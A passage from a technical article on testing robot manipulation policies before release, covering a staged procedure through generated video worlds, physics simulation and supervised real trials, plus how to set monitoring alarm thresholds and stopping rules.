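where ρ is the correlation between real and generated outcomes on single attempts. For a test that is right 74% of the time when half the attempts fail, ρ is 0.48, so the saving is 23%. At 90% accuracy it would be 64%. This method doesn't help much with rare failures, because a generated world that hides a slipping grasp gives no warning of how often grasps slip.

### A release procedure

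The steps below combine these tests. The thresholds are reasonable starting points, not an established standard, and a robot that works near people needs stricter ones.

1. **State the claim before testing.** An example is "this policy clears this type of table with a failure rate below 1%". Set aside starting photographs and object positions that played no part in generating clips or training the policy.

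2. **Check the generator.** Replay about 100 recorded attempts by earlier policies, half of them failures, and count how many failures the generator shows as successes. If it hides more than half, use it only to look for wrong objects and hazards, and ignore its success rates.

3. **Run every version in the generated world.** Use the same photographs for all versions and several hundred attempts for each. Drop versions that are clearly worse, but keep any that score close to the best, since the test may have the top few in the wrong order. If a generated robot touches a person or damages something, stop work on that version until someone has reproduced the scene with props or found the cause.

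4. **Replay the commands in a physics simulator.** Move the objects by a few millimetres, turn them, and vary the friction. Return a version to training if it succeeds only at the exact original positions. If a version does much better in the generator than in the simulator, check its training clips for false grasps.

5. **Run supervised real trials.** Begin at low speed with an operator at the emergency stop. If the plan is 300 trials without a failure, the first failure ends the test. Bad policies fail this test quickly, since one that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance of failing within 30 trials. The price is that a very good policy, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, would still fail the test 26% of the time.

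6. **Keep to the planned number of trials.** A team that sees one failure in its first 300 trials may be tempted to continue to 473 and allow that one. This raises the chance of passing a policy with a 1% failure rate from 5% to about 7.5%. After any change to the policy, the count starts again from zero.

7. **Release it in a limited setting and monitor it.** Start with a few robots in rooms like those in the trials, and have the robot stop and call a person when a monitor raises an alarm.

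The simplest way to detect a false grasp is to check the width of the gripper. If the fingers should be holding a pen 1.5 cm thick and they have closed to less than that, the hand is empty, and the robot should stop instead of continuing the task. A time limit on each step catches a policy that has frozen or keeps repeating the same miss. For policies that predict video, the gap between the predicted and real images is another signal. It rose before many of GreenWAM's failures in unfamiliar scenes.

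Engineers can set the alarm level for such a signal from successful trials. They record the highest value in each of n successes, sort these values, and place the alarm just above the k-th smallest, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 successes and α = 5%, k is 95. On average, no more than 5% of later successes will set off the alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. The calculation doesn't show how many failures the alarm will catch, which the team has to measure with real or staged failures.

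The monitoring also needs its own stopping rules. Any contact with a person should halt every robot running that policy. For ordinary failures, the team can compare the count with the failure rate it originally claimed. If the true rate is 1%, 500 attempts will produce about 5 failures, and 11 or more only about 1% of the time, so an eleventh failure within those 500 attempts is a good reason to withdraw the policy. The policy should also go back to step 3 if there is a new kind of object, a moved camera or a different room, because the real trials didn't cover those conditions.
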